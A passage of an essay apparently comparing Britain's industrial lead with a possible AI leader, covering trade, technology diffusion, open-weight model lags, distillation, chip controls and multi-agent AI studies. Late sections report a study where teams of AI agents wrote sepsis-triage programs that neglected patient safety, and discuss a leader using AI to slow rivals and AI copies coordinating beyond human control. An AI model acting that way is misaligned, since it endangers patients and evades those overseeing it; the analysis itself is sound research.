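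If he is right, the idea that a small lead compounded is mostly wrong. The two regions were roughly level, and then one received a large windfall. Feedback may have multiplied that windfall afterwards, but an observer in 1750 could not have predicted the winner from which region was slightly ahead.

The American half of the argument has not held up well. Robin Hanson's post *Britain Was Too Small* cites a model of British trade that Gregory Clark, Kevin O'Rourke and Alan Taylor published in the *American Economic Review* in 2008. They removed the Americas from the model and found that the Industrial Revolution would have looked much the same, because Britain could have bought cotton, sugar, corn and timber from Eastern Europe, the Near East and South Asia. Turchin also accepts that most of the food imports came too late to explain what happened before 1800.

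But Britain still needed to trade with somebody. When the three economists modelled barriers to all trade, which a victorious France might have imposed, British incomes rose by only 5 percent between the 1760s and the 1850s, compared with the actual 45 percent. They concluded that the Industrial Revolution was as large as it was because Britain had both new technology and the military power to keep markets open. Hanson infers that the Industrial Revolution is better understood as a Western European event than a British one, and that Britain gained little advantage over its neighbours by going first.

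The coal half of the argument is harder to dismiss, and it raises a question about what counts as a small edge. Britain had always had coal, but it was worth much less before there were engines to burn it, so income figures for 1700 would have missed most of its value. Income also doesn't fully reflect ocean-going ships, gun-making skills or legal limits on kings until something makes them economically valuable.

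Even measured by income, Europe's early lead may not have been small. In Maddison's figures for 1500, the Atlantic trading countries were 25 percent richer than China and India, and the rest of Western Europe was 48 percent richer. But urbanisation, which economists often use as a substitute for income in this period, was higher in China and India, where about 11.5 percent of people lived in towns, compared with 10.1 percent in the Atlantic countries. Nobody knows who was ahead in 1500, or by how much.

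### Using inventions more widely

Suppose Britain did turn an early advantage into a larger one after 1760. Many people assume it did so by inventing new products and profiting from them before anyone else could make them. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021) calls this the leading-sector explanation and compares it with another, in which a country gains by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. General-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, keep improving and have uses in many industries.

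If monopoly profits mattered most, Britain's gains should have come early and from cotton, its great export industry, whereas if diffusion mattered most, they should have come late and from many industries at once. Ding finds that the evidence favours diffusion.

Ding's main example is iron. In the late eighteenth century Britain developed Cort's puddling process, a cheap way to make wrought iron. Ding explains in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022) that iron goods were not a large share of British exports and earned no great monopoly profits. The process had its main effect on growth only from about 1815, after cheap iron had encouraged precision machining and manufacturers in many industries had begun to use iron machinery. Ding attributes Britain's success in adopting this machinery to its large pool of skilled mechanics,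 ordinary workers who could install, repair and adapt machines to new purposes.

If Ding is right, Britain's lead came mainly from how many of its own firms used the new techniques. Although Britain banned the export of some machinery, its lead was therefore not much like the hoard of secret discoveries in Kokotajlo's model. An AI company that kept its best model to itself would give up the advantage of widespread use, unless it could put the model to work across a whole economy by itself. But Ding studied only three industrial revolutions and chose them because they were important, so his finding is better as an account of Britain than as a general law.

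### Britain's share of world output

Tom Davidson's figure of 70 percent for the United States is based on the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output. The main text of his Forethought essay dates that rise to the Industrial Revolution, but a Forethought footnote gives it as 1 percent to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. The Industrial Revolution began more than halfway through that period. Maddison's estimates put the British share at about 1.1 percent in 1500, 2.9 percent in 1700, 5.2 percent in 1820 and 9 percent in 1870, so it had already grown to about two and a half times its 1500 level before Britain had a working steam engine.

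Population growth accounts for much of the rest. Our World in Data points out that Britain's total output grew far more than its average income because its population grew too. In Maddison's figures, Britain's share of the world's population roughly tripled between 1500 and 1900, from about 0.9 to 2.6 percent. Its income per head went from about 1.3 times the world average to about 3.6 times, a 2.8-fold increase. Multiplying the two increases gives approximately the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output.

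The American forecast depends heavily on the period and measure used for Britain's rise. Davidson multiplies the 1:3 ratio of American output to everyone else's by one version of that rise, and the following table multiplies it by others.

| British rise | Multiplier | Resulting US share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1900, as Davidson has it | 8 | 73% |
| 1700–1870 | 3.3 | 53% |
| 1500–1900, income per head only | 2.8 | 48% |
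| 1820–1870 | 1.8 | 38% |

Only the first version puts the United States comfortably above the half of world output it would need. Davidson could reply that population growth belongs in the comparison, since AI systems and robots would be additional workers and a country could build them much faster than Britain's population grew. That is reasonable, but it depends on his theory of what AI will do, and Britain's history provides little evidence for it. The method also can't identify which country will lead. In his footnotes, Davidson applies the same multiplier to China, which produces about a fifth of world output, and gets a share of two thirds.

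Maddison counts output where it was produced, so India's output is not included in Britain's even for the years when Britain ruled India. Adding it would have more than doubled Britain's share in 1870, but the increase would reflect conquest rather than growth. The empire did contribute to Britain's output at home by keeping trade routes open, and the model of British trade suggests that this mattered a great deal. A country that tried to repeat Britain's rise while cutting itself off from the rest of the world, as Davidson's leader might, would give up the trade that Britain depended on.

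### How Britain lost its lead

In 1870, Britain had higher output per head than any country except Australia (Institute of Economic Affairs, 2016), but its lead was already shrinking. *The decline and fall of Britain* (Works in Progress) reports that American industry already produced 50 percent more per worker than British industry by then, and twice as much by the eve of the First World War. Growth in British income per head fell from 2 percent a year to little more than 1 percent between 1873 and 1899, and to 0.84 percent between 1899 and 1914.

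The United States overtook Britain in income per head by the start of the twentieth century. Germany took longer. By 1913 its total output had passed Britain's in Maddison's figures, but the average German was still about a quarter poorer than the average Briton.

*British Economic Growth and Development* attributes the American and German overtaking of Britain mostly to workers moving out of farming, which happened later there than in Britain, and to improvements in services, rather than to factories. Catching up also gave followers faster growth for a time, much as in Lucas's model. But catch-up alone would have brought them level with Britain at best, and the United States went past it.

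Ding's explanation is that Americans were better at spreading machine tools. Britain, France and Germany were more advanced scientifically and built very sophisticated tools of their own, but American manufacturers used machine tools in far more industries to make standard, interchangeable parts. The Morrill Act, which funded universities in every state to teach practical subjects, helped raise the number of American universities from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades, and many of them trained engineers. Ding told Stanford HAI that Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but taught them mostly theory and kept them apart from industry.

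Britain's early start did not prevent any of this. Whatever feedback had carried it ahead was too weak, or too easy for other countries to share in, to keep it ahead for more than a few decades after its peak. Britain then became a follower and grew partly by borrowing technology and institutions from abroad.

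## How quickly can rivals copy the leader?

Britain tried to stop other countries from copying its industries. A 1719 law made it a crime to recruit artisans for work abroad, and in 1750 Parliament raised the penalty to a fine of £500 and a year in prison. Artisans who ignored an official order to come home could lose their property and their rights as British subjects. In 1774 Parliament banned the export of machinery for making cotton and linen, and later extended the ban to other trades.

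Samuel Slater was the best-known person to get round these laws. He had been an apprentice in a Derbyshire cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. In 1789 he sailed for New York, reportedly passing himself off as a farm worker and carrying no drawings. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already owned American imitations of Arkwright's machines, but nobody could get them to spin well. Slater built working ones from memory. By the end of 1790 Brown's firm was spinning cotton by water power, nineteen years after Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill.

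Others did much the same. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills and had a working power loom in Massachusetts by 1814. Parliament dropped the restrictions on artisans in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

The bans may have delayed the Americans, since nobody knows how soon they would have built a working mill otherwise. But the bans could not stop them for long when one trained person was enough to reproduce the machinery. Brown already had machines but could do little with them until Slater arrived.

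### Getting a technology and using it

Most countries took much longer than the United States to adopt new technologies. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

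The date when a technology arrives can be misleading, however. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) notes that the traditional measures count a company as an adopter whether one of its workers uses the technology or all of them do. Economists have long described diffusion with an S-shaped curve. Only a few firms use a new technology at first, and others learn about it from them, so adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off when nearly everyone has it. The curve fits the number of adopters well, but when Comin and colleagues measured how much people used each technology, it failed in 53 percent of 3,921 cases, often because use had no fixed ceiling.

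The usage lag is a better measure for comparing rivals. It is the number of years since the United States last used as little of a technology per head as another country uses now. Uruguay had long had electricity, but in 1990 it produced only as much per head as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. Spain had also had personal computers for a long time, but in 2002 it had only as many per head as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

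By about 1910, cotton mills in many countries had mechanical spindles and looms, and most of the difference in their productivity came from how intensively the mills used these machines. A mill where each worker minds six looms produces far more cloth per worker than one where each minds two, even if the looms are identical.

Comin and Mestieri compared both kinds of lag over two centuries in another paper, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2013). Mechanical spindles took about 120 years on average to reach a country after their invention, while the internet took about seven. Poor countries therefore caught up a good deal in how soon they got new technologies, but they fell further behind in how much they used them. In the paper's model, these two trends account for 80 percent of the widening income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

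Faster copying did not prevent divergence, because only the first use of a technology spread quickly. For AI snowballing, it matters whether a rival can match the leader's use of AI, which may happen much later than the first copy.

### How Japan learned to read about machines

Japan went from first adopting industrial technology to using it intensively faster than any other non-Western country. It opened to foreign trade in 1858, and the Meiji government, which took power in 1868, began reforming the state on Western lines. But income per head grew by only 0.6 percent a year between 1870 and 1883, and raw materials and other primary products still made up 80 percent of exports. Between 1883 and 1896, manufactured goods' share of exports tripled to around 60 percent.

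Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, attribute the change largely to books. They argue that people could not use the new technologies until someone had written down how they worked in a language those people could read.

To test it, they first counted technical books by collecting library catalogue entries in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 percent of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. There were plenty of books in Chinese, Hindi and Turkish, but hardly any of them were technical.

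Japanese was in the same position in 1870, and it had no words for much of what translators needed to describe. The government paid for technical dictionaries that supplied the words and then for a large number of translations. About 74 percent of the translators were government employees. By 1890 Japanese had more technical books than any language except English and French.

The two surges happened at about the same time, but Japan was changing in many other ways, so the timing alone proves little. Juhász and colleagues therefore asked whether the industries that could learn the most from British technology grew fastest. They measured how much each industry could learn by comparing the words in its English-language manuals with the words in British patents from 1780 to 1852. They used cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two texts are, which is 1 if the texts use words in the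 same proportions and 0 if they share no words.

Suppose we count only the words "spindle", "steam" and "kiln". They appear 3, 4 and 0 times in the patents, 4, 3 and 0 times in a spinning manual, and 0, 3 and 4 times in a charcoal manual. The spinning manual's similarity to the patents is then 0.96, and the charcoal manual's is 0.48. The real measure uses the full vocabulary and also ranks textiles high and charcoal low.

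They then combined these scores with trade records for 37 countries and colonies. In Japan, exports grew 12 percentage points faster a year between 1880 and 1910 in an industry whose score was one standard deviation higher. Productivity grew 1.2 points faster. The export effect is very large. For example, exports growing at 17 percent a year increase almost fivefold in a decade, while exports growing at 5 percent increase about 1.6-fold.

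They give several reasons for thinking that the books caused this growth:

- Other poor regions, which did not have the books, showed no such pattern on average. In some of them the industries closest to British technology did worse.
- Regions that spoke English, French, German or Italian did show the pattern, though more weakly.
- In Japan it appeared only after the translations. Until 1890 Japan resembled the rest of Asia, where growth was shifting away from the industries that used British technology most.
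- The score depends only on British patents and English manuals, so it can't simply reflect a decision by Japanese officials to translate books for industries that were already growing.

The timing is the strongest evidence here, because banks, railways and a new constitution would not obviously favour the industries that resembled British patents. But it comes from one country, and any other change in the 1880s that especially helped textiles would produce a similar result. Some Japanese firms also learned by other routes. The Osaka Spinning Company, which started production in 1883, bought its machines from Lancashire and relied on an engineer who had trained in a mill there. Juhász and colleagues describe access to technical knowledge as possibly necessary for industrialising, but not sufficient.

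Knowledge also travels faster when people can easily put it into words. *Spinning the Web* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2018) studies how the cotton trade changed as countries joined the telegraph network. Trade in intermediate goods such as yarn grew more than trade in finished goods, because buyers could specify yarn in a telegram but often wanted to inspect a sample of finished cloth. The telegraph also helped cotton technology spread, partly because countries imported more machinery.

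A country can have access to knowledge decades before it is able to use it, as Japan did. British patents were public, and by 1858 any foreigner could legally buy British machinery, but Japanese manufacturing took off only a quarter of a century later. Once Japan could use the knowledge, it caught up quickly. It had no modern cotton mills in 1870, but by 1910 its spinning and weaving mills produced 96 and 98 percent as much per unit of capital as British ones, respectively, compared with 79 and 66 percent for Chinese mills.

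### How AI developers learn from one another

AI knowledge is unusually easy to copy because so much of it is already text or numbers. Developers publish papers, and even an announcement with few details can help their competitors. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, it published a graph showing that o1 did better the longer it computed. Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, the following January.

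Papers tend to leave out failed experiments, but the researchers who ran them remember. When they change employers, they take this knowledge with them, much as Slater did, and no AI-producing country has tried to ban such moves on the scale of the British laws. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Knowledge also spreads through theft. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies.

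Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a competitor learn from a finished model without stealing anything. The competitor sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes far fewer resources than discovering how to get good answers in the first place. It works less well for getting ahead, since the answers show only what the stronger model can already do.

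A technology spreads fastest when its developer gives it away, as some AI developers do by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Brown's spinning machines were useless without somebody who understood them, whereas a downloaded model works as soon as someone installs it on suitable computers. But the download doesn't include the training data or the skills that produced the model, so it doesn't enable its new owner to make the next one.

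### How far behind the copies are

We can measure the lag of open-weight models much as we can measure Uruguay's lag in electricity. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on an index of AI capabilities and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer.

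| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. By 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both delays are very short by historical standards. Water-powered cotton spinning, for example, took nineteen years to spread from Derbyshire to Rhode Island.

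Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found an average lag of four months in general capability in early 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 figure of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

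The measured gap depends a good deal on the choice of test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. One plausible reason is that developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not. If so, the private tests are the better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work. At the other extreme, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Kimi ranked second in the world on another index when Moonshot launched it in October, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

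All these figures may understate how far ahead the leaders are, because they compare only public models. As Raschka notes, a laboratory may have reached the same score earlier with a private model. The figures also don't separate copying, such as distillation, from independent discovery, because they measure only how long a competitor takes to match a result.

### Distillation and chips

The US and China are now in a diplomatic dispute over how much Chinese developers copy American models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that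 July. Distillation is common and is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

How much distillation helps is the more important question for snowballing. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Detecting and blocking distillation could lengthen American companies' lead considerably if the official is right, but would achieve much less if the other two are, because Chinese developers would still have their own research and everything that others publish.

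A rival that copies software still needs chips to run it on. Moonshot had this problem in July 2026, when it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that this shortage made giving the model away commercially sensible, since other organisations could then run it on their own computers. That helps the model spread, but it does not help Moonshot train the next one.

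The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese developers have partly got round this by renting computers abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented computers abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

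Such a delay would make the lag much longer. If Moonshot still launched each model 64 days behind the leaders but went six months between releases, its best model would be about eight months behind just before the next one came out. With a year between releases, it would be about fourteen months behind. Less computing power would probably also make the models worse at launch.

Chip controls resemble Britain's ban on exporting machinery, but they are harder to get around as Slater did. A skilled mechanic could remember how a spinning frame worked and build one from wood and iron. Nobody can build an advanced chip that way, and even an engineer who knew exactly how ASML's chip-making machines worked would need years and a great deal of money to reproduce them. The controls therefore limit the ability to use knowledge, which Japan acquired more slowly than the knowledge itself.

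### Can copying keep up with AI-speed invention?

Everything so far is about people copying other people's work, sometimes with AI's help. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Davidson used the comments on Davidson's essay about one country outgrowing the world to discuss what would happen if AI did the inventing.

Kokotajlo expected leaks, spying and reverse engineering to stay at human speed. If AI sped up progress in China a hundredfold, American engineers would still need about as long as before to buy a Chinese product, take it apart, work out how it was made and start producing a similar one. By then the product would be obsolete. He also expected fewer secrets to leak, because few people, if any, would know the important ones once AI systems did the research, and a human spy could not join a team of AI systems in a data centre.

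Davidson agreed that there would be less spying, but thought competitors learn more from products and publications than from spies. Davidson also saw no reason for AI to speed up copying less than invention. A copier starts with more clues than an inventor, such as the product itself or a public demonstration, and could use AI to study them. If AI made invention a hundred times faster, it should make copying about a hundred times faster too.

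Kokotajlo realized from this reply that he and Davidson had been imagining different situations. Davidson had assumed that both the leader and the copiers would have powerful AI, while Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader would. Kokotajlo accepted that if Germany, France and Brazil had similar AI workforces, technology might spread almost a hundred times faster too. They therefore disagree about whether the laggards will have comparable AI soon enough to use it to copy the leader.

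The leader's advantage depends heavily on how long copying takes. Suppose copying a product takes people a year, and the leader is progressing at a hundred times the normal speed. The leader would then make a hundred years of normal progress while people copied that product.

| Copier's speed | Time to copy the product | Leader's progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal human speed | 12 months | 100 normal years |
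| 10 times faster | 5 weeks | 10 normal years |
| 100 times faster | under 4 days | 1 normal year |

A rival copying the leader is no worse off than an ordinary competitor today if its AI is as fast as the leader's, but copying is nearly useless without such AI. Kokotajlo thought a country whose AI was six months behind would be somewhere in between. In the scenario *AI 2027*, when the leading project's research is running at a hundred times normal speed, a project six months behind does not yet have AI that matches the best human researchers.

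Davidson estimated that six months of rapid software progress might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more capable. Davidson accepted that Germany might then be too slow to catch up with the United States by using Chinese AI, but saw two ways it might get better AI.

Germany might buy American AI. If several American companies had equally good models, they would compete for German customers, and some of those customers would use the models to copy American products. An American company with a monopoly would have good reason to refuse to sell to them. Kokotajlo expected such a company to keep its best AI for itself and sell only the second best.

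Germany might also catch up later. A burst of software progress has to end eventually, and laggards would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If building up robots and factories took many more years, they would still have time to copy. Kokotajlo expected the software burst and the industrial build-up to overlap, so the leader would have more than half of the world's useful productive capacity by the time the others caught up in software. Kokotajlo also doubted that the leader would leave them alone in the meantime, since it could use its AI to find ways to slow them down.

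History can't settle this question, because every industrial copyist, including Slater and the engineers of Meiji Japan, could think as fast and as well as the people they copied. Japan's rapid catch-up supports Davidson if the laggards have comparable AI, but there is no historical precedent for an industrial leader that could think a hundred times faster than its rivals.

Current lags give Davidson some support. A three-month lag is half the six months Kokotajlo discussed, and anyone with enough computers can use the model that trails the leader by three months. But that access depends on companies continuing to release strong models, which Kokotajlo's leader would stop doing. Even with the same model, a country with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies, so it could do less reverse engineering in the same time.

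### Whether the gains reach poorer countries

For most countries, which are not trying to compete with the leading AI developers, the issue is whether they can use AI well enough to keep their incomes from falling further behind. Imam and Temple (2026) argue in an IMF working paper, *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, that this depends less on access to AI than on a country's capacity to learn from it, adapt it and put it to work. They are particularly concerned about countries below a threshold of education and skills, where access alone may not be enough, and advise them to make AI easier to learn and apply.

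The obstacles are often basic. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (2026) lists weak electricity supply and internet connections, along with shortages of data, skills and good management. It recommends low-cost AI tools for particular tasks, adapted to local languages, over building frontier models. Japan's Meiji government also faced a language barrier and had to pay for translation, but a modern AI system can do much of that work.

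AI might also remove some of the need for local skills. *Six takes on AI and global development* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises Latham-Proença's argument that AI will put productive knowledge into the machines themselves, such as self-driving tractors and warehouse robots. A farmer would not need to understand a self-driving tractor the way a Japanese mill owner needed to understand a spinning machine. The main obstacle to catching up would then be paying for the machines. That is more hopeful for countries with few engineers, though they usually have little money too.

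Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren (2026) address the question directly in *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?*, a working paper published in November by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Björkegren has argued separately that additional intelligence is worth less in poor countries. Fewer people there do office and research work that AI can assist, less of the economy is digital, and the things needed to act on good advice are scarcer. An AI system can tell a rural clinic which drug a patient needs, but the clinic must still have the drug. Björkegren expects poor countries to benefit from what rich ones invent with AI, as they did from earlier inventions. They could benefit and still fall further behind, as most of them did after 1820.

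## Does it matter that Europe was many rival states and an AI could act as one?

Europe never acted as one. Its states readily sided with outsiders against one another. In 1536 Francis I of France allied with the Ottoman sultan against Charles V, the Holy Roman Emperor. Two centuries later the British and French East India companies fought each other in India, both with Indian allies.

A single AI model can run as millions of identical copies, which might all work towards the same goal. Such a united AI could go further than Europe did if division held Europe back, but it would lack one of Europe's main advantages if division made Europe strong.

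### Was division an advantage?

In *Escape from Rome*, the historian Walter Scheidel argues that the most important precondition for Europe's later dominance was that nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. Rome had ruled at least 80 percent of Europe's people, but no later power ruled more than about 20 percent.

A single ruler can end a promising project everywhere at once. In the early fifteenth century the Ming court sent huge fleets across the Indian Ocean, then stopped the voyages when opinion at court changed. In *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review of Scheidel's book, Koyama (2021) contrasts this with Europe, where thinkers could flee persecution and one state could avoid another's bad policies. Columbus, for example, found backing in Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. European rulers also competed for weapons and territory, as in Hoffman's tournament.

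Geography may explain why Europe stayed divided. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, simulated the growth of states from 1000 BCE to 1500 CE:

1. They divided the world's land into hexagons with a radius of 28 km, about a day's walk, and made each one an independent state.
2. In every five-year period, neighbouring hexagons might fight. Fertile ones fought more often.
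3. A state's chance of winning depended on the total productivity of all its hexagons, but rough terrain or extreme temperatures made it likelier that nobody would win.
4. The winner took the hexagon that the loser was fighting from.
5. Hexagons on a state's border sometimes broke away, especially in rough country.

Under these rules, a state three times as productive as its neighbour wins 75 percent of their wars on easy terrain. On very rugged terrain it wins only 25 percent, the neighbour wins about 8 percent, and the rest end without a conquest.

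Conquest snowballs in the model because each victory makes the next one easier. On average across 30 simulations, one state controlled nearly all of China by the end, while Europe was about as divided as if five equal states had shared it. Making all land equally fertile changed little. Removing the mountains, seas and climate barriers let Europe unite too, though later than China, whose fertile land is more compact. The two regions united at a similar pace only when Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues removed both the barriers and the differences in fertility.

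A self-reinforcing advantage can therefore stall if weaker rivals have somewhere to hold out. A country's own supply of chips, or its nuclear weapons, might protect it from an AI leader the way a mountain range protects a country from a stronger neighbor.

The simulation explains why Europe was divided, but it doesn't test whether division made Europe rich or powerful. Many other regions were divided without rising as Europe did. Southeast Asia had many small states, India had warring states, and China was often divided and at war before 1683. The city-states of ancient Greece and medieval Italy did grow rich, but they could not keep paying for defence against larger neighbours.

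Scheidel's supporters can reply that Europe's states were medium-sized, large enough to survive and small enough to compete. The simulation does produce medium-sized states in Europe and tiny ones in Southeast Asia. But this narrows the theory so much that it fits hardly any case except Europe. Koyama finds Scheidel's argument fairly persuasive, but notes that nobody can yet say how much fragmentation mattered, and that scholars have studied India and the Middle East less closely. Fragmentation clearly wasn't enough to cause Europe's rise, though it may have been necessary.

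If Scheidel is right, a single AI running everything would resemble Ming China more than Europe, because identical copies might all dismiss the same good idea. The AI could try to avoid this by assigning groups of copies to competing approaches, but they would still share any blind spots from their training.

### Rivals and disobedient agents

Rivalry also stopped any one state from dominating Europe. The Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon each tried, and each time other powers joined forces against them. Scheidel examines seven occasions between the sixth and early nineteenth centuries when someone might have rebuilt an empire on the Roman scale. He concludes that no small change in events would have made any of these attempts succeed.

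This balancing protected European states far more than it protected anyone else. Siam kept its independence partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer between their colonies. But in Africa, the European powers settled many of their competing claims by negotiation and divided up the continent. Competing AI developers, or competing AIs, might also agree to share the gains, which weakens the hope that they will keep one another in check.

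European states could not always control even their own agents overseas. Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico in 1519 against the orders of the governor of Cuba, who had given him command of the expedition. The governor sent a larger force to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and recruited most of its men.

The English East India Company had the same problem for much longer. A letter from London could take six months to reach India, so the directors' instructions were often out of date when they arrived. The company's employees traded on their own account and took large presents from Indian rulers. In 1784 Parliament declared its opposition to further conquest in India. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, nevertheless fought expensive wars of expansion. The directors eventually had him replaced, but the company kept most of the territory.

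Europe's expansion therefore didn't need a common plan, or even obedience, because many people could get rich or famous through conquest. Copies of an AI might have no trouble sharing a plan or following orders, since they can exchange messages in seconds and need not want wealth or fame for themselves.

### From computing power to copies

A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, while another copy of an AI model needs only the chips to run it. Computing power therefore largely determines how many copies a developer can use at once.

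Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* made a rough estimate of this number in October 2025. It used tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, as the unit of work:

1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running its models. They could perform about 10²⁵ calculations a day.
2. Its GPT-5 model probably needed between 100 billion and 600 billion calculations for each token. That implies roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. After combining this range with figures on how much people used ChatGPT, Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.
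3. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that took a person an hour, so it needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to match an eight-hour working day.
4. Dividing 19 trillion by these figures gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

A second method, based on how fast people think, gave about 80 million. Epoch AI combined the two into a central estimate of 7 million, with a range of 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks GPT-5 could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

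The number goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If that rate applied here, the money that paid for 7 million workers in 2025 would have bought about 90 million of the same quality a year later. In practice, developers spend much of the saving on running better models.

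A developer can also choose fewer copies that think faster. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a leading company uses 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. They would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed, but each would have fewer colleagues to coordinate with.

### Identical copies are not automatically a team

Having the same weights, having the same goal and working well together are separate things. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and all copies run from the same file share them. But if two people each ask a copy to book the last table at a restaurant, the copies have conflicting goals.

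Being identical can even make cooperation harder. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had AI agents send jobs to two simulated servers. In one test, the nine remaining agents each had one job to finish before the deadline. Server A, which had been out of service, could handle six jobs, and server B could handle two. All nine agents learned that A was working again.

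The group could have finished eight jobs by sending seven agents to A and two to B. But when the agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and knew how the server might recover, all nine went to A in every run. Six jobs succeeded and B went unused. Any one agent would have done better by switching to B, because its job had a two-thirds chance of succeeding at A and was certain to succeed at B. They all had the same information and reasoned the same way, so they made the same choice.

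Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without explaining what it was for. With two of the models they tested, agents with different numbers spread out more and finished more jobs than agents with identical numbers. So a small difference between copies can help them divide up work.

### Shared goals and neglected responsibilities

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers working on a common task. All the agents ran on the same Claude model.

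One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Reaching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 of them, which would raise the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between treating enough patients and staying within the cost limit.

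Teams generally gave up more safety than single agents did. When Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, worked in teams, its programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than when it worked alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 1 and 5 points for the last two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Stronger models were therefore not reliably better or worse in teams.

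Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Team members were less likely to test the whole sepsis program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it once they noticed. These three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task but explained the news results less well. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them.

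*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) looked at agents with different goals. In 77 scenarios, several people needed something from a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either one agent, the coordinator, served everyone, or each person had their own agent. The table gives the average results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message one another.

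| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
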